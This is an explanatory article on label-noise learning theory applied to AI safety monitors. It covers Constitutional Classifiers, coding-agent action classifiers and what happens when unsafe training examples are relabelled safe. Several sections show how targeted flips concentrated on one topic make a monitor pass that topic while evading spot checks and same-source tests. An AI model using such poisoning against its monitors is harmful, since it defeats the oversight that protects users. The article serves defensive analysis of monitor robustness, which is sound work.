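# Do learning-theory results on label noise bound the damage when unsafe examples are relabelled as safe in a monitor's training data?

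## Safety classifiers, their training labels and one-class flipping

A monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's outputs or actions and flags those it judges unsafe. Developers put monitors between a chatbot and its users to block help with weapons, and between a coding agent and a computer to block commands that nobody asked for. Many monitors learn from training examples labelled safe or unsafe. Some labels are wrong because annotators make mistakes or labelling software repeats its own errors, and anyone who can write to the dataset could change labels deliberately.

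Learning theory has dealt with wrong labels since 1988, when Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved that a learner can still find a good rule if each label is flipped at random with the same probability, provided that probability is below one half and the learner has enough examples. For a monitor, labelling an unsafe example as safe matters far more than the reverse error, because it teaches the monitor to let similar cases through. The protection the theorems offer when all the errors are of this kind depends on what they guarantee and on how developers build monitors.

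### From score to decision

A monitor computes a score for each case and lets the case pass if the score is below a threshold. Systems differ in how they handle cases above it. Anthropic trains monitors called Constitutional Classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a first version with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier computes a new score at every token (a word or part of a word), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. When the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, the system instead hands the request to a less capable model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

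Monitors for AI agents score the agents' actions. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its coding agent overstepped, such as deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction. The agent's "auto mode" runs each tool call through a classifier that can block the call. Anthropic extended this mode to most individual and team plans in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents runs after the agents have acted and sends alerts to staff, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand.

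A table of counts is enough to define the error rates. Suppose a monitor handles 10,000 cases, of which 200 are unsafe:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor fails to flag. In this example it misses 40 of 200, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, which is 98 of 9,800, or 1%. The share of unsafe cases in the data, written π, is 2%.

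Overall accuracy in this example is 98.6%. A monitor that flags nothing gets 98%, because it is right about every safe case. The monitor in the example catches four-fifths of the unsafe cases, yet its accuracy is less than one percentage point higher. The gap shrinks as unsafe cases become rarer. OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, over tens of millions of agent sessions. If no other sessions were unsafe, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been at least 99.99% accurate.

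Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more unsafe cases but also flags more safe ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes using a "safety margin". The company set its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably benign, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from false positives instead, setting thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This roughly fixes how often ordinary users are refused, but the false-negative rate still depends on the quality of the classifier, which depends on the labels.

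Two-stage systems make this trade-off at each stage. In the production version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations) screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then averages the two scores. During a month-long trial in production, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation. An unsafe exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches the larger classifier, so the second stage can remove false positives but cannot recover the first stage's misses.

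Auto mode shows the same pattern. Its second stage cut false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but false negatives on 52 real overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%, according to a summary on the website gu-log (2026). That 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The website Hyrax reports that in a later, larger test the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a false-negative rate of 11%, while human testers who saw the same commands stopped 143.

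### Where the labels come from

For Constitutional Classifiers, people write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should permit and block, and a language model writes most of the examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. A model without safety training generates requests across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. Contractors also supply ordinary harmless requests, which help keep false positives down.

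An example's label thus depends largely on the category for which the model wrote it, and errors are possible in both directions. If the model includes forbidden detail while writing for a permitted category, an unsafe example is labelled safe. If it declines to write the harmful text, a harmless refusal is labelled unsafe, and Sharma and colleagues use a second language model to filter out those refusals. Every example in the contractors' pool is labelled harmless, so the only possible labelling error there is an unsafe example labelled safe.

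In the 2026 system, a label of 1 means that an exchange contains harmful content requiring refusal. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on "soft" labels, the probabilities of harm that a larger Constitutional Classifier assigned to each exchange, rather than on the synthetic data's original hard labels. They found that the hard labels worked about as well. However, soft labels change the kind of error to expect. If the larger classifier regularly misses a kind of harmful exchange, those exchanges will always be labelled with a low probability of harm, and more data from the same source will not correct the error.

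Some cases have no obvious right label. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) falls under high-risk dual use. The company says that legitimate and harmful cases differ in their context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The same text can come from a security consultant or a criminal. If "unsafe" refers to the sender's purpose, an input x can only be given a probability p(x) of being unsafe, and for such requests p(x) is not close to 0 or 1. If "unsafe" means "in a category that the policy blocks", the text may be enough to determine the label, but the consultant would then be blocked too.

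### One-class flipping

One-class flipping means relabelling some unsafe training examples as safe while leaving the labels of safe examples unchanged. If a share π of the training examples is unsafe and a share ρ of those is relabelled, the share of all labels flipped is τ = πρ.

In a training set with the proportions of the table, 200 unsafe examples among 10,000, relabelling 60 of the unsafe examples as safe gives a ρ of 30% and a τ of 0.6%, so the labels are still 99.4% accurate. Relabelling all 200 would raise τ to only 2%, even though the monitor would have no unsafe examples to learn from. Spot checks do not help much to detect the flips either. After 60 flips, 9,860 examples are labelled safe, and a reviewer who draws 100 of them at random has a 54% chance of seeing no error.

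Someone who builds a synthetic training set can make half of it unsafe, whatever the unsafe share of real traffic. The same ρ of 30% then gives a τ of 15%, and a reviewer would quickly find wrong labels at that rate. Readers can infer little about the damage from the share of wrong labels unless they also know π.

Flipped labels also distort test results when the test set comes from the same source as the training data. Suppose the 60 flipped examples all concern one topic, and the monitor has learned to pass that topic and catch all other unsafe examples. If a test set of the same size also has 60 unsafe examples on that topic labelled safe, the monitor will appear to catch all 140 unsafe cases, though its real false-negative rate is 30%. A better monitor that correctly flagged those 60 would score worse, because they would count as false positives, at a rate of 0.6%, which is six times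 an allowance of 0.1%. The remedy is to test on a clean audit set, in which someone has checked the labels independently of the training labels.

Developers often lack ground-truth labels and compare a monitor with another model instead. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, when assessing its own conversations, flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier rated high-priority. Its real false-negative rate could be higher than the 22% implied by the first figure, because the calculation excludes harmful conversations that both models missed.

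Developers also relabel unsafe examples as safe for good reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution for Fable 5 to exempt benign uses, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%, and the new classifier still generally fired on harmful content and dual-use research. In the dataset, such a revision looks the same as one-class flipping, because content once labelled unsafe is now labelled safe. Deciding whether the new labels are correct requires judging, from outside the dataset, whether the content is in fact harmful.

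### What PAC learning promises

Most theorems about label noise use the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which involves a family of rules, a sample of labelled examples and two small numbers, ε and δ.

A toy monitor might check each request for 20 features, such as the name of a restricted chemical or a question about quantities, and flag the request if any feature on a chosen list is present. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are 2²⁰ possible lists, about a million. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses rules of this form as an example of a family. The learner draws examples independently from some distribution of requests and picks a rule. The rule's error is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a fresh request from the same distribution. Under a PAC guarantee, this error is below ε with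 probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

The standard way to pick is error minimisation, which means choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels; the literature calls it empirical risk minimisation. The analysis is simplest when the problem is realizable, meaning that some rule available to the learner makes no errors on clean data. Consider a bad rule, one with error above ε. The chance that it agrees with all of m clean examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). With 2²⁰ rules in the family, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most 2²⁰ · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

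m = (20 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,700 examples are enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the family's size, so even large families can be learnable.

Counting the possible rules doesn't work for linear probes, because their weights can take any value and there are therefore infinitely many rules. Theorists instead use the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible way. A threshold on a score has VC dimension 1 because it can flag or pass any single case, but it can't flag the lower-scoring of two cases and pass the higher-scoring one. A linear probe on d activations, with an adjustable offset, has VC dimension d + 1. The number of examples that a guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to this dimension.

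The guarantee limits overall error, which makes it weak for a monitor. Overall error equals π times the false-negative rate plus (1 − π) times the false-positive rate, so an error below ε only implies a false-negative rate below ε/π. With ε = 1% and π = 2%, the toy monitor could miss almost half of all unsafe requests and still satisfy the theorem. Lowering the limit on the false-negative rate to 5% requires ε = 0.1% and ten times the examples, about 17,000. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe, the same limit requires more than three million examples. A balanced training set avoids this problem, because the limit is 2ε when π is one half. But the theorem then applies to requests drawn the same way as the training set, and synthetic requests may differ from what users send.

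Realizability is also doubtful. If the same text is sometimes harmful and sometimes not, no rule based only on the text can be right every time. Without realizability, the aim becomes an error within ε of the error of the best rule in the family, and that rule may still miss many unsafe cases.

### Amount, class and selection

The points above don't involve wrong labels. When labels are wrong, the effect depends on how many are flipped, in which class, and who or what selects them.

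The amount of label noise alone can be a poor guide to the damage, because a single error can make some learners fail. For the toy monitor, a simple procedure starts with a list of all 20 features and removes every feature that occurs in an example labelled safe. This works on clean, realizable data. But if one unsafe example is labelled safe, the procedure permanently removes all of that example's features, including whichever one made it unsafe. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, describes the corresponding problem for conjunctions, which are rules that require several features at once. It recommends learners that rely on the statistics of large samples instead of on any one example. Error minimisation partly does this, since it weighs each label against all the others.

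Because unsafe examples are rare, the effect of flipped labels depends on which class they come from. If 0.6% of the labels in the 10,000-example set are flipped at random, about 59 of the 60 errors fall on safe examples and about one on an unsafe example. One-class flipping puts all 60 on unsafe examples. The overall share of wrong labels is the same, but one-class flipping mislabels about 50 times as many unsafe examples, a ratio of 1/π, where π is the unsafe share of the set.

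Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by how examples are selected for corruption. Under noise, a random process decides which examples can be corrupted, even if an adversary then decides what to do with them. Under poisoning, an adversary with a budget chooses the targets. The formal noise models differ mainly in how much of this choice they allow. Suppose again that ρ is 30%, and that 60 of the 200 unsafe examples concern one topic. If the flips are random, about 42 of those 60 keep their unsafe label, and minimising error still tends to favour flagging the topic. If an adversary uses the whole budget on the topic, all 60 are relabelled as safe, and minimising error favours letting the topic through.

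## Theorems on random label errors: the Angluin–Laird guarantee

In the mildest noise model, called random classification noise, label errors occur purely at random. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate it with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of searches. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, or an innocent traveller is blamed for contraband that someone else hid in their luggage. Formally, each input x is drawn from a fixed distribution and given its correct label, which is then flipped with probability η. This probability is the same for every input, and the flips are independent. The rate η must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about the correct rule.

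With enough examples, a learner can reach any desired accuracy under this noise, even if η is 49%. Adversarial noise is much more harmful because the noise rate then limits how low the error can go, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

### Why the right rule still fits best

Take a rule with true error e. It disagrees with an observed label in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)η. Adding these gives

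observed disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × e.

At η = 20%, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, a rule with 1% true error disagrees with 20.6%, and a rule with 5% true error disagrees with 23%. At η = 40%, the three figures are 40%, 40.2% and 41%. Noise narrows the gaps between the rules' disagreement rates but doesn't change their order, so the rule with the fewest expected disagreements also has the lowest true error. Diochnos points out that this holds even if no rule in the family is perfect.

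For a monitor, this narrowing can leave only a small gap between the correct rule and a wrong one. In the earlier training set of 10,000 examples, 60 of the 200 unsafe ones concern a single topic. A rule that misses only that topic differs from the correct rule on just those 60 examples. At η = 20%, random noise flips about 12 of the 60 labels, so the correct rule disagrees with about 12 labels there and the other rule with about 48. At η = 40%, the figures are 24 and 36. That lead of 12 typically fluctuates by about 8 from one sample to the next, and a learner that compares a million rules is likely to find some wrong ones that fit the flipped labels by chance.

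Random flips also relabel safe examples as unsafe. At η = 20%, about 160 of the 200 unsafe examples keep their label and about 1,960 safe examples join them, so more than nine in ten "unsafe" labels are wrong. Error minimisation can still find the right rule, because most labels are correct in any large group of similar examples.

### How many examples it takes

The sample must be large enough that a bad rule, meaning one with true error of at least ε, is unlikely to match the labels better than the correct rule by chance. By the identity above, a bad rule's expected disagreement is higher than the correct rule's by at least ε(1 − 2η). If every rule's disagreement on the sample differs from its expected value by at most half of that gap, no bad rule can have lower disagreement on the sample than the correct rule.

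Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives the chance that m examples mismeasure a particular rule by that much. It is at most 2e^(−mε²(1−2η)²/2). For a family of |H| rules, the chance of mismeasuring any of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting this equal to δ, and replacing the unknown η with an upper bound η_b that the learner knows, gives

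m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

For a million rules and δ = 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Known upper bound on the noise rate, η_b | Examples for ε = 1% | Examples for ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350,000 | 35 million |
| 0.2 | 970,000 | 97 million |
| 0.4 | 8.8 million | 880 million |

Even the sample size in the first row is about 200 times the 1,700 examples that were enough for the toy monitor, whose family of rules was about the same size. Most of the difference comes from the proof method. When the learner knows that the labels are clean, a single disagreement eliminates a rule, and the number of examples grows as 1/ε. With noisy labels, the learner has to estimate disagreement rates instead, and the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality makes the number grow as 1/ε². Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already calculated a better bound, which grows only as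 1/ε even with noise.

The factor of (1 − 2η)² cannot be avoided in the worst case, however. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that even learners that receive their examples as quantum states can need a number of examples at least proportional to d/((1 − 2η)²ε), where d is essentially the VC dimension of the family. Compared with clean labels, noise multiplies this bound by about 2.8 at η = 20%, 25 at η = 40% and 2,500 at η = 49%.

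For families with infinitely many rules, such as linear probes, a quantity based on the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. Laird also showed that random noise does not change which families are learnable. The learnable families are those with finite VC dimension.

### Estimating the noise rate

Developers rarely know an upper bound on η in advance, but Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can find one from the noisy data. A perfect rule (e = 0) has an expected disagreement rate of exactly η, and no other rule has a lower expected rate. The lowest disagreement rate in the family therefore estimates the noise rate.

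Their procedure first guesses that η is at most 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half each time. In round r it draws a new sample, finds the lowest disagreement rate, and stops if this is below the current guess by more than 2^−(r+2). Suppose η is really 20% and there are again a million rules. With δ = 5%, the first round takes about 580 examples. The lowest disagreement rate will usually be not far below 20%, so it exceeds the 12.5% cut-off and the procedure continues. The second round takes about 2,400 examples and has a cut-off of 31.25%, so the procedure stops there and returns η_b = 37.5%.

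Three thousand examples is few, but the resulting bound is loose. Using 37.5% in the formula instead of 20% raises the requirement at ε = 1% from 970,000 examples to 5.6 million. Diochnos proves that η_b is at least a quarter as far from one half as η is, so the requirement grows by at most a factor of 16.

The estimate also assumes that the family contains a perfect rule. If the best available rule has a true error of 5%, the lowest disagreement rate at η = 20% is 23%, the same as for a perfect rule at η = 23%, so the learner cannot distinguish the two cases. Overestimating the noise only means that the learner needs more data. For a monitor, it would be more dangerous to take a low disagreement rate as proof of good labels, because flips confined to a rare unsafe class barely raise that rate.

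### Statistical queries

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple families, so a bound on the number of examples needed does not guarantee a practical algorithm. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, identified a large class of learners that avoid this search. These learners use only estimates of probabilities, each accurate to within a stated tolerance, rather than individual examples. One such probability is the probability that a request contains a certain word and is safe.

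In the toy monitor, a single example labelled safe was enough to strike a feature off the list. A statistical learner instead estimates, for each feature, what share of the requests containing it are safe. For a feature that belongs on the list, the true share is zero. Noise turns a true share s into η + (1 − 2η)s, by the same arithmetic as before, and a learner that knows η can reverse this:

s = (observed share − η) / (1 − 2η).

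At η = 20%, about 20% of the requests containing a feature that belongs on the list will be labelled "safe". For a harmless word, where 90% of the requests containing it are really safe, the figure is 74%. About 50 requests containing each feature are usually enough to tell the two apart, and no single wrong label determines the result.

Angluin and Laird had already used this idea for one family of logical formulas. Kearns proved that it works for every efficient learner that uses only such queries, at any noise rate below one half. If η is unknown, the learner can try closely spaced values, learn a rule with each, and keep the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels.

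Almost every family then known to be efficiently learnable from clean examples can also be learned this way. The main exception is parity rules, whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of certain features is present. Kearns proved that no efficient learner can find parity rules from statistical queries. Whether another efficient method can learn them from noisy labels was still an open problem in September 2026, according to *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026). A monitor is unlikely to need a parity rule, so this gap should matter little to developers.

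The way these learners treat rare features could matter to developers. A learner cannot get a reliable estimate for a feature that rarely appears, so it ignores features below some frequency. In the algorithm for conjunctions in *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, the cut-off is ε/8n, where n is the number of features. For 20 features and ε = 1%, this is one request in 16,000. Ignoring such features adds very little to the overall error, but if one of them is the name of a restricted chemical, the monitor will pass every request in which that name is the only warning sign.

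### From overall error to missed unsafe cases

Rare features are one case of a more general problem. The guarantee limits overall error, but the false-negative rate can be as high as ε/π. Angluin and Laird blur this distinction in their customs example, where they set ε = 0.2 if it is acceptable to identify smugglers at least 80% of the time. Their formal definition counts errors over all travellers, so if smugglers are rare, a rule that flags no one is well within the tolerance. Kearns uses the same fact in one of his algorithms, where always answering "negative" is accurate enough if positive examples are rarer than ε.

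At π = 2%, lowering the limit on missed cases from half to 5% means lowering ε from 1% to 0.1%. With clean labels, this took ten times as many examples. In the Angluin–Laird bound, it takes 100 times as many, or 97 million at η_b = 0.2.

Some of this hundredfold increase may be avoidable. Laird's better bound implies that about ten times the data is enough in principle, but a practical algorithm may not achieve that. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, studied linear rules with a margin, meaning that no example lies very close to the boundary. In principle, the data needed to learn these rules grows roughly as 1/ε. Their efficient algorithm needs data growing as 1/ε², and they proved that efficient statistical-query learners need at least this growth when ε is small. Their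 proof uses cases where one class makes up a share of about ε of the data. A monitor's situation is much like these cases, because a useful limit on missed cases requires an ε no larger than the unsafe share.

*Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) traces the difficulty to the uniformity of the noise. In its setting, inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions, and a linear boundary cuts off a rare class. All the rare examples lie beyond the boundary, so their average position shows which way it faces. Uniform noise obscures this direction by mixing in mislabelled examples from the bulk of the common class, like the 1,960 safe examples mixed with 160 unsafe ones above.

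Careful annotators tend to make a different kind of mistake, mostly on ambiguous cases. Mazumdar and colleagues show that if errors become rarer with distance from the boundary, the average of the examples with the rarer label still points in the right direction, even if labels right at the boundary are nearly random. When the rare class makes up about ε of the data and d is large, their method needs about d/ε examples, while the best efficient learners for uniform noise need about d/ε². After a first batch of such data, a learner can also use uniformly noisy labels and need only about d/ε of them. These results assume an idealised distribution, but they suggest that some carefully labelled data could help a developer much more than its size implies.

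A balanced training set also reduces the number of examples needed here. Setting ε = 2.5% guarantees a false-negative rate of at most 5% on requests like those in the set, and at η_b = 0.2 this takes only about 160,000 examples. But the limit on the false-positive rate is then also 5%, which is 50 times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% with a balanced set requires ε = 0.05% and about 390 million examples.

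All these amounts of data would be enough for any distribution of inputs. A real monitor may do much better with much less data, but the evidence for that has to come from testing it.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem makes four assumptions, each of which is doubtful for monitors: labels are flipped independently of one another, the flip rate is the same for all inputs, some rule in the family makes no errors on clean data, and deployment inputs come from the training distribution.

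A larger sample is more informative to the extent that its examples are independent. In Anthropic's synthetic data, software turns one example into many by translating and paraphrasing it, and a wrong label on the original would presumably carry over to the copies. Ten copies of one mislabelled example count as ten in the formula, but they provide little more evidence than one.

Kearns showed that the flip rate may vary over time, even in bursts during which every label is wrong, as long as the average stays below a limit under one half. The rates must be fixed before anyone draws the examples, so they cannot depend on the examples' content. A labelling tool that malfunctions for an afternoon would therefore do limited damage, but the theorem does not cover a tool that regularly mislabels one topic.

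The lack of a perfect rule weakens the guarantee just as it does with clean labels. Angluin and Laird also remark that their official's rule might not apply to customs traffic elsewhere in the country. This problem is harder for a monitor, because people who want to get past it can look for requests that it misclassifies.

The assumption of a single rate is the one that matters most for one-class flipping, and Angluin and Laird give an example of what can happen without it. There are only two possible inputs, a and b, and the correct rule accepts both. In a monitor's terms, both are unsafe and the monitor should flag both. Input a makes up 10% of the examples and has a flip rate of 0.6. Input b makes up the other 90% and has a flip rate of 0.48. The average flip rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.492, which is below one half. The four possible rules have these expected disagreement rates:

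| Rule | From a | From b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag both (correct) | 0.060 | 0.432 | 0.492 |
| Flag only b | 0.040 | 0.432 | 0.472 |
| Flag only a | 0.060 | 0.468 | 0.528 |
| Flag neither | 0.040 | 0.468 | 0.508 |

Error minimisation selects the rule that flags only b, so the monitor passes every request of kind a. Its true error is 10%, all of it from missed unsafe cases. Collecting more examples with the same flip rates makes error minimisation more likely to select this wrong rule.

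The example doesn't depend on the average being so close to one half, because the flip rate of b has no effect on whether the monitor flags a. If every label on b were correct, the average flip rate would be 6%, and the wrong rule would still disagree with fewer labels than the correct one, 4% against 6%, because most of the labels on a are wrong. The rarer a is, the lower the average can be. For the topic with 60 examples in 10,000, 31 wrong labels would be enough if the family contains a rule that passes just that topic, and the average flip rate would be 0.31%.

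Limiting the flip rate of each input, rather than the average rate, does protect the correct rule. Suppose no input has a flip rate above η_b, where η_b is below one half. Each input that a rule gets wrong then adds at least 1 − 2η_b times that input's share of the data to the rule's expected disagreements. If the family contains a perfect rule, that rule still has the fewest expected disagreements, and the sample bound above still holds. Diochnos calls this model Massart noise. A developer who knows only the overall share of wrong labels in a dataset cannot tell whether the dataset satisfies this condition.

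## Theorems on random errors confined to the unsafe class

Class-conditional noise relabels each unsafe example as safe with one fixed probability and each safe example as unsafe with another. When only unsafe examples are flipped, the second probability is zero and the first is ρ, apart from chance variation in the sample. Diochnos lists this case as one-sided classification noise.

The Angluin–Laird theorem assumes one flip rate for all labels, so it does not cover this case directly. A small change to the counting argument behind it gives a limit of one half on ρ, whatever the share τ of all labels that are wrong.

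### Counting disagreements again

Assume that some rule in the family is perfect on clean data. Any other rule has two kinds of error. Let a be the share of all examples that are safe but flagged, and b the share that are unsafe but passed. The rule disagrees with an observed label in three situations:

- It flags a safe example. The label is always correct here, so this adds a.
- It passes an unsafe example that kept its label. This adds (1 − ρ)b.
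- It flags an unsafe example that lost its label. This adds ρ(π − b).

The sum is

observed disagreement = πρ + a + (1 − 2ρ) × b.

The perfect rule has a = b = 0, so it disagrees with a share τ = πρ of the labels. As long as ρ is below one half, every error of either kind raises the expected number of disagreements, so the perfect rule has the fewest. One-class flipping shrinks only the weight of misses, whereas uniform noise shrinks the weight of both kinds of error by the same factor.

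Take the earlier training set again, with 10,000 examples, 200 of them unsafe and 60 of those on a single topic. The expected numbers of disagreements are:

| Rule | ρ = 30% | ρ = 45% | ρ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Correct, except that it flags 10 safe examples | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| Correct, except that it passes the 60-example topic | 84 | 96 | 108 |
| Flags nothing | 140 | 110 | 80 |

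At ρ = 60% the ranking is reversed, because most unsafe examples are now labelled "safe" and a rule agrees with more labels if it passes them. Above one half, minimising error favours rules with more misses and fewer false positives, so no rule scores better than one that flags nothing. Most families contain such a rule. The toy monitor flags nothing if its feature list is empty, and a linear probe flags nothing if its offset is extreme enough. At exactly one half, every rule without false positives ties with the correct one.

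The rule that flags nothing can match more of the training labels than the correct rule does, even when nearly all labels are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 examples are unsafe, 60 flips bring ρ to 60% and τ to 0.6%. The correct rule then has 60 mismatches and the rule that flags nothing has 40. If half the examples are unsafe, 2,000 flips make 20% of all labels wrong, but ρ is only 40%. The correct rule still matches more labels, with 2,000 mismatches against 3,000 for the rule that flags nothing.

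These are expected values, and a small topic can by chance have a larger share of its labels flipped. Suppose that the 200 unsafe examples cover 20 topics with ten examples each, and that the family includes rules that pass any one topic. Minimising training error then selects a rule that passes a topic if at least six of its ten labels flip. At ρ = 30%, each topic has about a 5% chance of this, so the chance of losing at least one of the 20 is 62%. With 100 examples per topic, the chance of losing at least one falls to about 0.02%. A rate below one half therefore protects a topic only if the dataset has enough examples of it.

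### Sloan's theorem

Robert Sloan proved a stronger result for malicious classification noise, which includes random one-class flipping as a special case. In this model, an adversary gets access to each example's label with probability η and can then flip it or leave it alone, taking into account all earlier examples and choices. Sloan showed that error minimisation works under this noise with the same number of examples as under uniform noise. The formula from the previous section applies unchanged, provided that the family contains a perfect rule and η_b is below one half.

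In a short proof, Diochnos first has the adversary flip every label it may touch, then restore some of them. The flips alone are ordinary uniform noise, so with enough examples the correct rule disagrees with fewer labels than any bad rule does. Restoring a label removes one disagreement from the correct rule's count. It also removes one from a bad rule's count if that rule is right about the example, and adds one if it is wrong. The correct rule's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two with each restored label, and error minimisation still rejects every bad rule.

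Uniform noise becomes one-class flipping if the adversary restores the labels of all the safe examples and none of the unsafe ones. At η = 30%, uniform noise flips about 60 unsafe labels and 2,940 safe ones in the training set above. The correct rule then has 3,000 expected disagreements, and the rule that passes the 60-example topic has 3,024. Restoring the 2,940 safe labels lowers these counts to 60 and 84, so the correct rule still has 24 fewer. Its advantage over the rule that wrongly flags 10 safe examples grows from 4 to 10. So the asymmetry of one-class flipping does not in itself void the guarantee.

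"Malicious" is a misleading name for this noise, as Diochnos remarks, because the adversary can only reduce the number of wrong labels compared with uniform noise. Chance picks which examples the adversary can flip, so it cannot concentrate all its flips on one topic.

*PAC-Learning with Label Noise* (Jabbari Arfaee, 2011) states that the theorem extends from finite families to all families with finite VC dimension, such as linear probes. It omits the proof because the argument closely follows Laird's for uniform noise. The guarantee still bounds only overall error, so the false-negative rate can again be as high as ε/π.

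The proof also relies on the family containing a perfect rule, because restoring a correct label adds a disagreement for any rule that is wrong about that example. Suppose the choice is instead between two imperfect rules. Rule A flags 15 safe examples and misses no unsafe ones. Rule B flags no safe examples but misses 20 unsafe ones, a false-negative rate of 10%. A makes fewer errors, and under uniform noise at 30% it also has fewer expected disagreements, 3,006 against 3,008. Under one-class flipping at 30%, A has 75 expected disagreements and B has 68, so error minimisation chooses B.

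In the identity, a miss counts 1 − 2ρ times as much as a false positive. At ρ = 30%, 2.5 misses weigh as much as one false positive, and at ρ = 45%, ten misses do. Few monitors are likely to have a perfect rule available, so in practice minimising error under random one-class flipping will lead to monitors that miss more unsafe examples, well before ρ reaches one half.

### Different flip rates in different regions

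Annotators may be more reliable on some topics than on others. *PAC Learning with Constant-Partition Classification Noise and Applications to Decision Tree Induction* (Decatur, 1997) introduced a model that can represent this. It divides labelled examples into a fixed number of regions, by input and true class, and gives each region its own flip rate. Class-conditional noise is the case with one region per class. A finer division could give each topic its own rate.

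Decatur showed how to learn efficiently under this noise for any family that is learnable from statistical queries. These queries are the estimated probabilities that Kearns's learners use in place of individual examples. At the time, every family known to be learnable under uniform noise was learnable this way. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, so the algorithms people already use may not tolerate the noise. Decatur found that the core of the common methods for building decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions, was not robust even to uniform noise, and proposed a modification based on statistical queries.

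A later result has its conclusion as its title. Ralaivola, Denis and Magnan (2006), in *CN = CPCN*, proved that constant-partition noise (CPCN) is equivalent to uniform classification noise (CN) as far as learnability is concerned. In Jabbari Arfaee's statement of the theorem, the following four properties of a family of rules always occur together:

- A learner can learn the family from clean labels.
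- A learner can learn it under uniform noise with a rate below one half.
- A learner can learn it under constant-partition noise with every region's rate below one half.
- The family has finite VC dimension.

"Learn" here means reaching any desired accuracy with a number of examples that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The equivalence does not guarantee that both kinds of noise require the same number of examples, that a fast algorithm exists, or that a learner designed for one kind will work unchanged for the other. It also does not cover regions where the flip rate reaches one half.

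That last condition must hold in each region separately, so an acceptable average over the unsafe class is not enough. If a labelling tool mislabels 60% of the unsafe examples on the 60-example topic and about 17% of the other 140, ρ is again only 30%. However, most labels on the topic are wrong, so a monitor trained to minimise error will tend to classify the topic as safe, as in Angluin and Laird's example with two inputs.

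### Learning when most unsafe labels are wrong

The collapse at one half comes from minimising the number of errors, and the data may still contain enough information to find the correct rule. Diochnos gives the usual condition for class-conditional noise: the two flip rates must add up to less than one. One-class flipping satisfies this at any ρ below 100%. At ρ = 60%, 80 of the 200 unsafe examples are still labelled unsafe, and no safe example has that label.

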